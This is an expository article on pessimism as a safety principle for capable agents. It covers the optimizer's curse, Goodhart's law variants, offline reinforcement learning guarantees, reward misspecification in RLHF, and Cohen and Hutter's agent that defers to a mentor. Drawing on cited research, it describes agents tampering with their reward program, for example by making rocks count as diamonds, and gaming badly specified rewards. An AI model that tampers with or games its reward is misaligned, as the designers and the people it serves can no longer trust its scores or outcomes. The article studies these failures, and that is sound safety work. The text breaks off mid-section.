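# Limits of pessimism as a safety principle for capable agents

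## Why the best-looking option tends to be overrated, and how pessimism corrects for it

In decision theory and AI research, pessimism means ranking options by a low or worst-case estimate of their value instead of by the best estimate. Economists have used the idea to describe people who avoid bets whose odds they do not know. AI researchers use it because a machine that compares many plans and carries out the one it scores highest will often choose a plan whose score is wrong. Pessimism lowers the scores of plans the machine has little evidence about, which tilts its choice toward plans that have already worked. This is attractive for AI safety because many of the worst plans a capable system could find are presumably ones nobody has tried. How much protection pessimism gives depends on where the wrong scores come from.

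An agent is any system that chooses among options, such as a program that picks chess moves or a robot that picks a route. It scores the options with an evaluator, which may be a value function (a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation), a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an outcome) or a world-model that predicts the reward itself. The simplest agent scores every option and chooses the one with the highest score. Evaluator error is the gap between an option's score and its true value to the people the agent serves.

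### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the evaluator is unbiased, meaning that its estimate for any single option is right on average. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will still get less than predicted, on average, because that option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and called the average shortfall the expected disappointment.

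Their simplest case, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is zero plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation of the error, its typical size, is called the "error spread" below.) The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a standard AI textbook quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse therefore gets worse as the agent compares more options, but each added option increases it by less.

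Ben-Haim's two-line version of the proof compares the best-looking option, A, with the truly best option, B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so selection doesn't bias its error, which averages zero. A's error must therefore average zero or more.

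The expected disappointment is greatest when the options are identical. When their true values lie far apart, noise seldom changes which option comes out on top, and the disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the original figures to an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are spaced one error spread apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time.

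Errors shared by all the options do much less damage than errors that differ from option to option. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks too good, but their ranking may hardly change. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overrated on average. If the two estimates are always too high or too low together, the chosen option is not overrated on average.

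When every estimate is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though the agent expects too much of it. If some estimates are noisier than others, that option may no longer be the best bet. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, with an error spread of $2, and five actions that each lose $20, with an error spread of $100. The agent will probably choose one of the losing actions (on those numbers, the chance is about 90%). Noisier estimates are more likely to be wildly high. They are wildly low just as often, but an agent that picks the highest estimate ignores the low ones.

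### Four ways for a score to part from value

Noise is only one of the sources of evaluator error covered by Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies them to "robust delegation", the problem of handing one's goals to a successor more capable than oneself.

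- Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse under another name: the score is true value plus noise, and selecting for a high score also selects for high noise.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection carries the agent to options unlike those in its data, where the relation between score and value that held in the data no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when score and value have gone together without the one producing the other, so that pushing up the score leaves the value where it was, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
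- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent, with goals of its own, manipulates the score.

Language models provide an example of the causal kind. Good answers may tend to be long because they are informative, and a reward model may then learn to score length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of hard optimization against learned reward models, describes how selecting answers that score highly on such a reward model yields longer answers that are no better. The adversarial kind needs no outside enemy, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because a search through a rich enough space of options can turn up some that themselves implement adversarial strategies.

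The regressional and extremal kinds are easy to confuse because both produce a high score and a disappointing result. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional kind, the noise has the same distribution everywhere. A high score is therefore still evidence of high value, but weaker evidence than it seems, and a suitable discount corrects for the difference. Picking basketball players by height alone is an example. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest will not be as good as the trend suggests.

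The extremal kind involves no noise. Suppose an option is described by a single number x and has true value x − x²/100, while an evaluator that has seen only values of x between 0 and 10 uses the rule "value equals x". Within its data, the rule is never off by more than 1. At x = 100 the score is 100 but the true value is zero, and at x = 150 the true value is −75. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where the rule is a simplification that was harmless in the observed range. They also describe a change in regime, where the relation itself differs between regions, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Demski and Garrabrant compare the noise-driven kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation. Mild optimization may give no sign of an extremal failure, because the agent is still in the region where its rule is good.

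They also suggest that the failures appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. An agent that has dealt with noise has handled only the regressional failure, which is the mildest.

### Raising the score by tampering

An agent that is part of the world it acts on may also be able to get a high score by changing its reward function. The usual mathematical models rule this out by treating every agent like a chess program, which cannot alter the rules of its game. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that real agents are rarely in that position, because their reward functions are part of the environment and ordinary actions may be able to change them.

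Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent has reason to do this. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The observed reward depends on sensors, a program that computes the reward, and often some channel through which people update the program. The agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Tampering can meet both conditions, whether the agent changes the program or the feedback that trains it, or changes the information that the program receives.

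Everitt and colleagues use the running example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock there. If it could also alter the program that keeps score, it could earn points by making rocks count as diamonds. The researchers also cite a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent might use such a bug to set its own score. They distinguish this kind of tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without interfering with it.

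Tampering differs from the optimizer's curse in a way that matters for pessimism. A world-model may be correct in predicting a very high reward from seizing the reward program. The evaluator error is treating that reward as a measure of what people wanted, and predicting the reward more accurately does not remove that error.

Demski and Garrabrant describe one way to discourage an agent from tampering with its evaluator. The agent judges each plan with its current evaluator, rather than by the score it would receive after the plan had altered that evaluator, so a plan to take control of the evaluator scores badly. This removes one motive for tampering, but someone still has to supply an evaluator whose judgments can be trusted.

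### Two forms of pessimism

The commonest form of pessimism subtracts something for uncertainty:

pessimistic score = estimate − k × error spread

The amount subtracted is the uncertainty penalty, and k sets its size. At k = 0 the agent is a plain maximizer. As k grows, options with large spreads fall in the ranking relative to options with small spreads.

The spread depends on coverage, meaning how well the agent's data represent the options or situations in question. If one trial of an option measures its value with a spread of 4, the average of sixteen independent trials has a spread of 1, because the spread falls with the square root of the number of trials. An option that the agent has tried often therefore carries a small penalty, and one it has barely seen carries a large one. (In practice the agent has to estimate the spread too.)

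The other form keeps a set of models and assumes the worst of them. It comes from economics, where Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave it an exact footing. A conventional decision-maker has one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision-maker has a whole set C of distributions, computes the expected utility of an option under each, and keeps the lowest:

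value of option f = minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

It then picks the option for which this minimum is highest, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the agent considers any share of red between 30% and 70% plausible. A bet that pays 100 on red is worth 30 to the agent, because in the worst case only 30% of the balls are red. The same bet on black is also worth 30. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so this mixture is worth 50. Gilboa and Schmeidler call a taste for such hedges uncertainty aversion, meaning that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They also assume certainty-independence, which means that mixing two options in the same proportion with the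 same sure thing never changes their order. From these conditions and a few standard requirements, such as consistent rankings, they prove that the decision-maker must act as if it were taking the minimum over some set C.

The two forms of pessimism, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty and taking the worst case over a set of models, give the same result in a simple case calculated by Ben-Haim. Let the set contain every model on which an option's true value lies within k error spreads of its estimate. The lowest value in that range is the estimate minus k spreads. Raising k enlarges the set, which lowers the worst case and makes the agent more cautious. The two forms differ when the models in the set are more irregular, as when the agent takes the lowest score from several separately trained networks.

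### A worked example

Suppose a familiar option has a true value of 10 and an estimated value of 10, with a standard error of 1. A hundred unfamiliar options each have a true value of 5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of a hundred such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest estimate among the unfamiliar options averages about 5 + 2.5 × 4 = 15.

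| | Familiar option | Best-looking unfamiliar option |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 5 |
| Estimate | 10 | about 15 |
| Error spread | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate minus twice the spread | 8 | about 7 |

The plain maximizer takes the unfamiliar option, because it estimates that option at 15 and the familiar one at 10, and gets 5. The pessimist with k = 2 scores the unfamiliar option at 7 and the familiar one at 8, so it takes the familiar option and gets 10.

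The margin is thin, since when the best of the hundred estimates takes its average value, the familiar option wins only if k exceeds about 1.7. The best estimate also varies between draws. In roughly a quarter of them it exceeds 16, and even a pessimist with k = 2 then takes an unfamiliar option and gets 5. A pessimist with k = 3 makes this mistake in about one draw in forty, and the plain maximizer makes it in almost every draw.

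In the table, the best unfamiliar option has a pessimistic score of 7, which is still above its true value of 5. Two spreads below the estimate would be a safe lower bound for an option chosen in advance, but the agent chose this one because it had the highest estimate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) makes the general point that selecting a winner makes both conventional estimates and conventional confidence intervals unreliable. The penalty still protects the agent here, but only because the familiar option scores above 7.

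Ben-Haim's notes also run the calculation in reverse, to find how many spreads of error an option could absorb before it fell below some required value. If the agent needs at least 7, the familiar option can absorb three spreads and the unfamiliar one only two. If it needs 12, the familiar option falls short even without any error, while the unfamiliar one can absorb three quarters of a spread. An agent that follows this cautious standard will therefore prefer the riskier option when its required value is high enough.

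### Bayesian shrinkage and risk aversion

Smith and Winkler's own remedy was not pessimism. They advised the decision-maker to start with a prior, a probability distribution over what such options are usually worth, and to combine each estimate with it by Bayes' rule. The July 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) identifies the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. With a normal prior and normal errors it comes to this:

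corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Noisy estimates get a small w and move most of the way back to the prior mean, which is why statisticians speak of shrinkage.

Suppose the agent in the example believes that options in general are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. For the unfamiliar option, w is 9/25, so the estimate of 15 shrinks to 8.6. For the familiar option, w is 9/10, so the estimate of 10 shrinks to 9.5. The Bayesian agent therefore also takes the familiar option, without being pessimistic. If the prior is right, the corrected estimates are free of the optimizer's curse, because each is the average true value given all the estimates the agent has seen, and the agent learns nothing more by noticing which is highest.

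Shrinkage therefore gives estimates that are accurate on average, whereas pessimism deliberately gives low ones. Shrinkage raises the estimates of poor-looking options as well as lowering those of good-looking ones, so an unfamiliar option with an estimate of 1 rises to about 3.6. Subtracting a penalty of two spreads from the same estimate lowers it to −7. An agent can also shrink the estimate first and then subtract twice the remaining uncertainty. In the example, this gives about 7.6 for the familiar option and 3.8 for the unfamiliar one, a much wider margin than the 8 and 7 that the penalty alone gives.

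Shrinkage depends heavily on the prior. If the standard deviation is 4 instead of 3, the corrected estimates become 9.7 and 10.0, so the Bayesian agent switches to the unfamiliar option and gets 5. Demski and Garrabrant object more generally that one should trust a Bayes estimate only under realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. They consider this objection even more serious for extremal failures, where the prior has to account for problems in regions the data never reached. They also discuss the quantilizer, a remedy that limits the search instead of correcting the scores. It picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options.

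Pessimism also differs from risk aversion, although both make an agent look cautious. Risk aversion concerns odds that the agent knows. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure 10 to a fair coin toss for 20 or nothing. A maxmin agent whose utility equals the payoff is indifferent, because with a fair coin its set C holds a single distribution, under which both options are worth 10. If the coin's chance of paying out could instead be anything from 30% to 70%, the toss is worth 6 in the worst case, so the maxmin agent takes the sure 10. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, the utility function represents the attitude to known odds, and the minimum over C represents the pessimism.

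An agent can be risk-averse without being pessimistic, and vice versa. Risk aversion alone gives little protection against a bad evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly scores an untried plan as a certain 15, a risk-averse agent sees no gamble to avoid. A pessimistic agent would lower the score, provided it recognizes how little evidence supports the 15.

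## The argument that pessimism protects an agent from its own evaluator

An agent does harm through its evaluator when it picks an option that the evaluator badly overrates. If the agent knows which scores might be badly wrong, it can mark those scores down, and the option that then comes out on top should be about as good as it looks. The argument needs four premises:

1. Harmful evaluator errors lie where the agent is uncertain.
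2. The agent's stated uncertainty bounds its error.
3. The uncertainty penalty stays large enough for the amount of search.
4. What the agent does instead is safe.

Suppose a household robot gives a plan a score of 90, and the plan's true value is −50. Premise 1 holds if the robot has little evidence about the plan, but fails if it has plenty of misleading evidence. Premise 2 requires the robot to report a possible error of at least 140. Premise 3 requires the reported bounds to hold even for the most overrated plan the robot can find, whether it compares ten plans or ten million. If all three premises hold, the robot rejects the plan and does something else. It might stand still, clean the way it always has, or, like an agent designed by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, ask a mentor (a human or trusted policy that can choose in its place). Premise 4 is that this fallback does no harm.

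The first two premises overlap, because an agent with a correct bound on every error could make large errors only where its bound is large. They are worth separating because premise 1 fails when the data are misleading, and premise 2 fails when the agent overestimates how much its data reveal about an unfamiliar option.

### Learning from a fixed record

The best mathematical support for the argument comes from offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses the rewards that actions have produced to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the offline version, the agent has only a fixed record of past actions and can't try anything new before it commits to a policy. Hospital records and recordings of human drivers are typical sources, since experimenting on patients or in traffic is dangerous.

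Optimism is useful to an agent that can experiment, because the agent can try an action that might be good and correct its estimate from the result. An offline agent can't make that correction. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) describe the problem as a spurious correlation between the agent's choice and the errors in its estimates. This is the optimizer's curse with unequal noise. An agent that simply picks the action with the highest estimate may choose a worthless action tried once over a good one tried a thousand times. Their pessimistic algorithm addresses this by subtracting the uncertainty bonus that experimenting agents add.

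### The proof for a single choice

Let v(a) be the true value of option a and e(a) the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the agent also has a number G(a) for each option, and every estimate lies within G(a) of the true value. The pessimistic agent picks the option p with the highest value of e − G. Call the truly best option b. Three inequalities then give the result:

- v(p) ≥ e(p) − G(p), because the estimate for p is too high by at most G(p).
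- e(p) − G(p) ≥ e(b) − G(b), because p has the highest pessimistic score.
- e(b) − G(b) ≥ v(b) − 2G(b), because the estimate for b is too low by at most G(b).

Chaining them together gives

v(p) ≥ v(b) − 2G(b)

The agent therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best option. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about any other option, including the one the agent chose.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021). They regard the result as folklore and note that it holds whatever the structure of the problem. They credit a slightly stronger version to Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare's *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020). That version replaces b with any option c, so that v(p) ≥ v(c) − 2G(c). If the best option is poorly documented but a decent one is well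 documented, the agent will do at least nearly as well as the decent one.

The same steps give a much weaker result for a plain maximizer. If q is the option with the highest estimate, then v(q) ≥ e(q) − G(q) ≥ e(b) − G(q) ≥ v(b) − G(b) − G(q). The loss can be as large as G(b) + G(q), and q may be the option the agent knows least about.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 options with true values between 0 and 1, and each observed reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The record holds 400 trials of the best option and one trial of each of the others. Xiao and colleagues use an error bound of this form:

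G(a) = √(2 log(k/δ)) / √n(a)

where k is the number of options, n(a) is the number of trials of option a, and δ is the chance of failure one will tolerate. With δ at 5%, G is about 0.2 for the best option and 3.9 for each of the others. The pessimist loses at most about 0.4. The plain maximizer's guarantee allows a loss of about 4.1, which is no guarantee at all when values differ by at most 1.

The assumption that G bounds every error takes the place of premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 enters through k, the number of options. Because the agent chooses p after seeing all the estimates, the bound has to hold for all the options at once, and G must grow with k to make that likely. G grows slowly here, increasing by about half when k goes from 100 to a million. But that figure depends on knowing how the noise behaves, which an agent with a learned evaluator may not know.

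The proof is relevant to premise 4 only through the comparison option c. If some well-documented option is good, the agent will get nearly as much value as that option would give, but if every documented option is bad, the agent can do something bad without violating the guarantee.

### The proof for a sequence of choices

Most agents make many decisions in a row, and an early error can lead them into situations the record barely covers. Jin and colleagues extend the result to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, where it estimates the reward of each action in each situation, subtracts a penalty, and keeps the highest score for each situation. At each earlier step, it estimates an action's immediate reward plus the score of the situation the action leads to, then subtracts a penalty and keeps the highest score in the same way. It also limits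 every score to between zero and the most reward the agent could still collect.

The penalty must satisfy a demanding condition. With high probability, it must be at least as large as the error in the one-step estimate for every situation, every action and every step simultaneously. If it is, then

shortfall of the learned policy ≤ 2 × total penalty along the best policy's path

where the shortfall is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, and the total is an average over the paths that the best policy might take. With one step, this is the 2G(b) of the simple proof.

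The proof splits the shortfall into three parts. The first is overestimation along the learned policy's path. The spurious correlation adds to the shortfall here, because the policy and the errors come from the same data. The penalty keeps this part at or below zero. The second is underestimation along the best policy's path, which is at most twice the penalty at each step. The third comes from failing to pick the highest-scoring action, and it can't add to the shortfall if the agent always picks that action.

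Suppose the best policy takes ten steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and the penalty is 0.05 at every step along its path. The learned policy then falls short by at most 1 out of a possible 10. If the record lacks even one of those steps, the penalty there may be as large as all the reward that remains to be earned, and the guarantee can become vacuous.

The learned policy can do better than the people whose behavior was recorded. If drivers often took a slow road and sometimes a fast one, the agent can learn to take the fast one every time, provided it appears often enough in the record. Jin and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is some task and dataset on which the expected ratio of its shortfall to the uncertainty along the best path is at least a fixed constant. They prove this for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and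 their own algorithm matches this lower bound up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

### Why data on one good policy are enough

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure how well the data cover a policy by comparing how often the policy would take each action in each situation with how often that combination occurs in the data. The largest ratio is called C, and a higher C means worse coverage. If a policy spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10. With n data points, the error in the policy's estimated value is roughly proportional to √(C/n), so a policy with ten times the C needs ten times the data for the same accuracy.

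A plain maximizer's guarantee depends on the largest C among all the policies it might choose, which is called all-policy coverage. A pessimist's guarantee depends only on the C of the policy we want it to match, which is called single-policy coverage. The plain maximizer needs the extra data to rule out bad policies that might look better than the good one because their estimates are inaccurate. The pessimist marks down every policy it knows little about, so it doesn't need evidence that those policies are bad.

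Jiang and Xie give an example in which all-policy coverage is hopeless. Suppose an agent makes H decisions, has A actions at each, and ends up somewhere different for every sequence of choices. There are A^H paths, and however one collects the data, C is at least A^H for one of them. With two actions and 20 decisions, A^H is about a million. If half the data follow one good path, C for that path is only 2. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, makes a similar point about Go, where almost any position is reachable under some policy, so covering all policies means covering nearly the whole game.

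Guarantees based on single-policy coverage still require strong assumptions about the evaluator. In the version proved by Jiang and Xie, the set of functions the agent considers must include the true value function of every candidate policy. The set must also satisfy a closure condition for the policy one wants to match. Under this condition, adding one step of reward to the value that any function in the set predicts afterwards must give another function in the set. Adding functions to the set can break this condition, so a more flexible evaluator may not satisfy it. According to Che's overview of known results, if the first requirement is weakened to cover only a single policy's value function, some tasks cannot be solved with any practical amount of data, even when the data cover a good policy.

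These are realizability assumptions, and large neural networks are not guaranteed to meet them. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying the linear results to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence. Offline learning remains poorly understood when the true function is outside the set of functions considered. The theorem is therefore good evidence that pessimism works when the error bounds are right, but it helps less with finding correct bounds for the systems people actually build.

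### Optimism does as well in the worst case

Xiao and colleagues dispute the claim that pessimism is the uniquely best way to use fixed data. They consider agents that add α/√n to the estimated value of an option with n trials. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it a plain maximizer, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For fixed numbers of trials, all these agents, from a full penalty to an equally large bonus, have the same worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor. No other algorithm can have a substantially smaller one.

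If an agent has data from 10,000 trials of one option and a single trial of another, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will choose the familiar option, which is a mistake if the other is better, while a sufficiently optimistic agent will choose the unfamiliar option, which is a mistake if it is worse. The two losses can be equally large.

Comparing the algorithms case by case doesn't identify a best one either. Every algorithm has environments where it loses far more than some other algorithm with near-optimal worst-case performance, and the ratio of their losses grows without limit as the data increase.

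They do find two reasons to favor pessimism. The first is that the cases that suit it are more common, at least if chance determines which options the data cover. Suppose the data cover a random five of ten options thoroughly and include one trial of each of the others. The pessimist then has a better guarantee than the optimist for at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. The optimist has the better guarantee only if the data thoroughly cover the bad options but not the good ones. Simulations that measured actual losses rather than guarantees agreed with this calculation. With two options, pessimism and optimism each did best in half the cases, and as the number of options grew, pessimism did best in nearly all of them.

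The second reason is a different standard of success. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value from the data if one already knew which option was best. By this standard, the pessimist is within a slowly growing factor of the optimum, while the plain maximizer and the optimist can be worse by any margin. Jin and colleagues' optimality result also depends on weighting the loss by uncertainty about the best policy.

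Pessimism does better under the weighted standard because that standard penalizes an agent little for missing a good option that nobody had documented. A company looking for a profitable new product might not accept this, but it seems more defensible for safety. The tie in the worst case depends on true values lying between 0 and 1, so that missing an excellent option is as bad as choosing a terrible one. If an untried action could cause a disaster far larger than any benefit it might bring, choosing a terrible option is the worse mistake.

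Pessimism can also fail to distinguish a good option from a bad one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must choose between two responses without knowing the reward function. Each response is worthless under at least one reward function the agent still considers possible, so both get a worst-case score of zero and the agent has no basis for choosing the good one. This is consistent with the simple proof, because the uncertainty about the best response is as large as the whole reward at stake.

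### When the recorded reward is wrong

In all these results, an option's value means the actual reward it would produce under the reward function that generated the record. Jin and colleagues call this assumption "compliance": the rewards and next situations in the data must come from the same task that the agent will face. They describe it as minimal, which is true in statistics, but it leaves out a large part of the safety problem because the reward in the record may differ from what people wanted.

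Let r(a) be the average reward that an unlimited number of records would show for option a. Evaluator error then has two parts:

e(a) − v(a) = [e(a) − r(a)] + [r(a) − v(a)]

The first bracket is estimation error, which comes from having limited data. The second is reward error, the difference between the recorded reward and the true value to people. Call it d(a). The theorem bounds estimation error, so what it really establishes is that r(p) ≥ r(c) − 2G(c). In terms of true value, this becomes

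v(p) ≥ v(c) − 2G(c) − [d(p) − d(c)]

More data reduce G but leave d unchanged. If the record overstates every option by the same amount, the last bracket is zero and no harm follows. If it overstates some options more than others, the agent has a reason to prefer the more overstated ones, and a penalty for thin data will not stop it when the data are plentiful.

Language models provide a practical case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a misspecified reward as a mixture:

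reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

where the spurious feature is something that the preference data reward although it has no intrinsic connection to whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose α is 0.5. One answer has an acceptability of 0.8 and none of the spurious feature, so its reward is 0.4. Another has an acceptability of 0.5 and the full spurious feature, so its reward is 0.75. With a thousand ratings of each and a noise of 1 per rating, a penalty of three error spreads subtracts about 0.1 from both. The pessimist still picks the worse answer, and collecting more ratings would only make it more confident.

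Several recent methods apply pessimism to this kind of training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes optimizing the lowest reward given by any reward model that fits the human comparisons well enough. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a penalty equal to the variance of the reward estimate divided by 2β, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. A smaller β lets the model change more and also increases the penalty, which is the direction premise 3 requires. Both methods address uncertainty about which reward best explains the human judgments. If those judgments favor the wrong answers, more comparisons make the methods converge on the wrong reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats the learned reward as a surrogate for what people value, and examines how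 reliable it remains in the regions where optimization will search for high scores.

A wrong reward does not always lead to bad behavior. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on many standard datasets, offline agents learned good and safe policies even when the rewards were zero everywhere or the exact negative of the true ones. Pessimism gave those agents an incentive to stay within the situations the data covered, and the data came mostly from good behavior. The protection therefore depends on people having kept bad behavior out of the data. Pessimism may also protect against reward errors in options nobody has tried, since those options carry a large penalty anyway, but an option with a long record carries almost no penalty, even if its reward error is large.

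## A worst-case agent that avoids unprecedented events

The guarantees for learning from a fixed record compare the agent's total reward with that of a well-documented policy. Someone worried about catastrophes instead wants assurance that the agent won't do something terrible and unprecedented. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a result of this kind for an agent that learns while acting in the world. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers never describe the event to it.

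In a simple world, an agent could avoid novelty by taking only actions it has seen a mentor take in the same state. That rule isn't enough in a complex world, where the same state hardly ever recurs and an action that was safe last year may be dangerous now. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore has to judge how well its experience applies to a new situation.

### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models. Each one gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it then does the following:

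1. It takes the world-models in order of their current weight until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
2. It applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to these top models and selects the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward, called the pessimistic value. Later rewards count for less, and the total always lies between 0 and 1.
3. It decides whether to follow this policy or to let the mentor choose the action.

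A higher β brings more models into the top set. Suppose there are four world-models and two plans:

| World-model | Weight | Value of new plan | Value of familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 0.8, the agent considers only models A and B. The worst case is 0.7 for the new plan and 0.6 for the familiar one, so it takes the new plan. When β is 0.95, it also considers C. The worst case is then 0.1 for the new plan and 0.5 for the familiar one, so it takes the familiar plan. When β is 0.98, it considers all four models, and both plans have a worst case of zero.

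The agent also keeps a set of mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy, and uses them to decide whether to defer. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current weights, and computes how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value plus a random positive amount. If the pessimistic value is 0.5, the mentor's computed reward is 0.8 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, as in the example with β at 0.98. To keep the agent from deferring forever for this reason, the designers must make every real reward greater than some small positive number.

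### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's actual policy is among its mentor-models. Under these assumptions, they prove that as time goes to infinity, the value of the agent's own policy becomes at least as high as that of the mentor's policy, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.

Both results depend on the fact that in Bayesian learning, a world-model loses weight if its predictions keep differing from the truth. Eventually all the top models predict the consequences of what the agent actually does nearly correctly, so the worst-case prediction among them is nearly correct too. As long as the mentor seems to do better, the agent keeps deferring and learns how much reward the mentor's way of acting earns. If the mentor does earn more, the pessimistic value of acting like the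 mentor rises until the agent does at least as well on its own.

Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. A bound on the total reward lost relative to the best policy is impossible, because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair. The agent may also never stop asking, even though its probability of deferring approaches zero. If that probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would defer about 14 times in the first million steps and infinitely many times overall.

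The agent can do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, so the mentor averages ¾. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. An observer who keeps count will eventually become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether extreme pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it does not.

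### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety result concerns an event E, which Cohen and Hutter define as a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens when the agent's actual history becomes one of them. The proof uses a second model, called the punishing model here, which matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

Until E happens, the punishing model and the true model make the same predictions, so the evidence can't favor either. If the punishing model began with a thousandth of the true model's weight, that ratio stays the same until E happens. The models the agent leaves out weigh less than 1 − β in total, so the punishing model must be one of the top models as long as its own weight is greater than 1 − β.

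While the punishing model is in the top set, any policy that causes E with its next action has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses a policy with a worst-case value above zero or, if there is none, defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause E if E has never happened before. Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. The guarantee is only probabilistic because an unlucky run of observations could reduce the weight of the true model, and with it the weight of the punishing model.

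The proof does not require E to be bad, so there is a punishing model for a harmless event, such as the first use of a green pen, just as there is for a disaster. Some events are also unavoidable, such as the arrival of the year 2030. If E is that event, every option at midnight causes E, so an agent that takes the punishing model seriously gives every option a value of zero and defers to the mentor. The agent discards that model when rewards continue as normal in the new year.

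### How pessimistic the agent has to be

The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent:

probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / (c·w)

Here w is the true model's prior weight, and c is the punishing model's prior weight divided by w, so the punishing model's prior weight is c·w.

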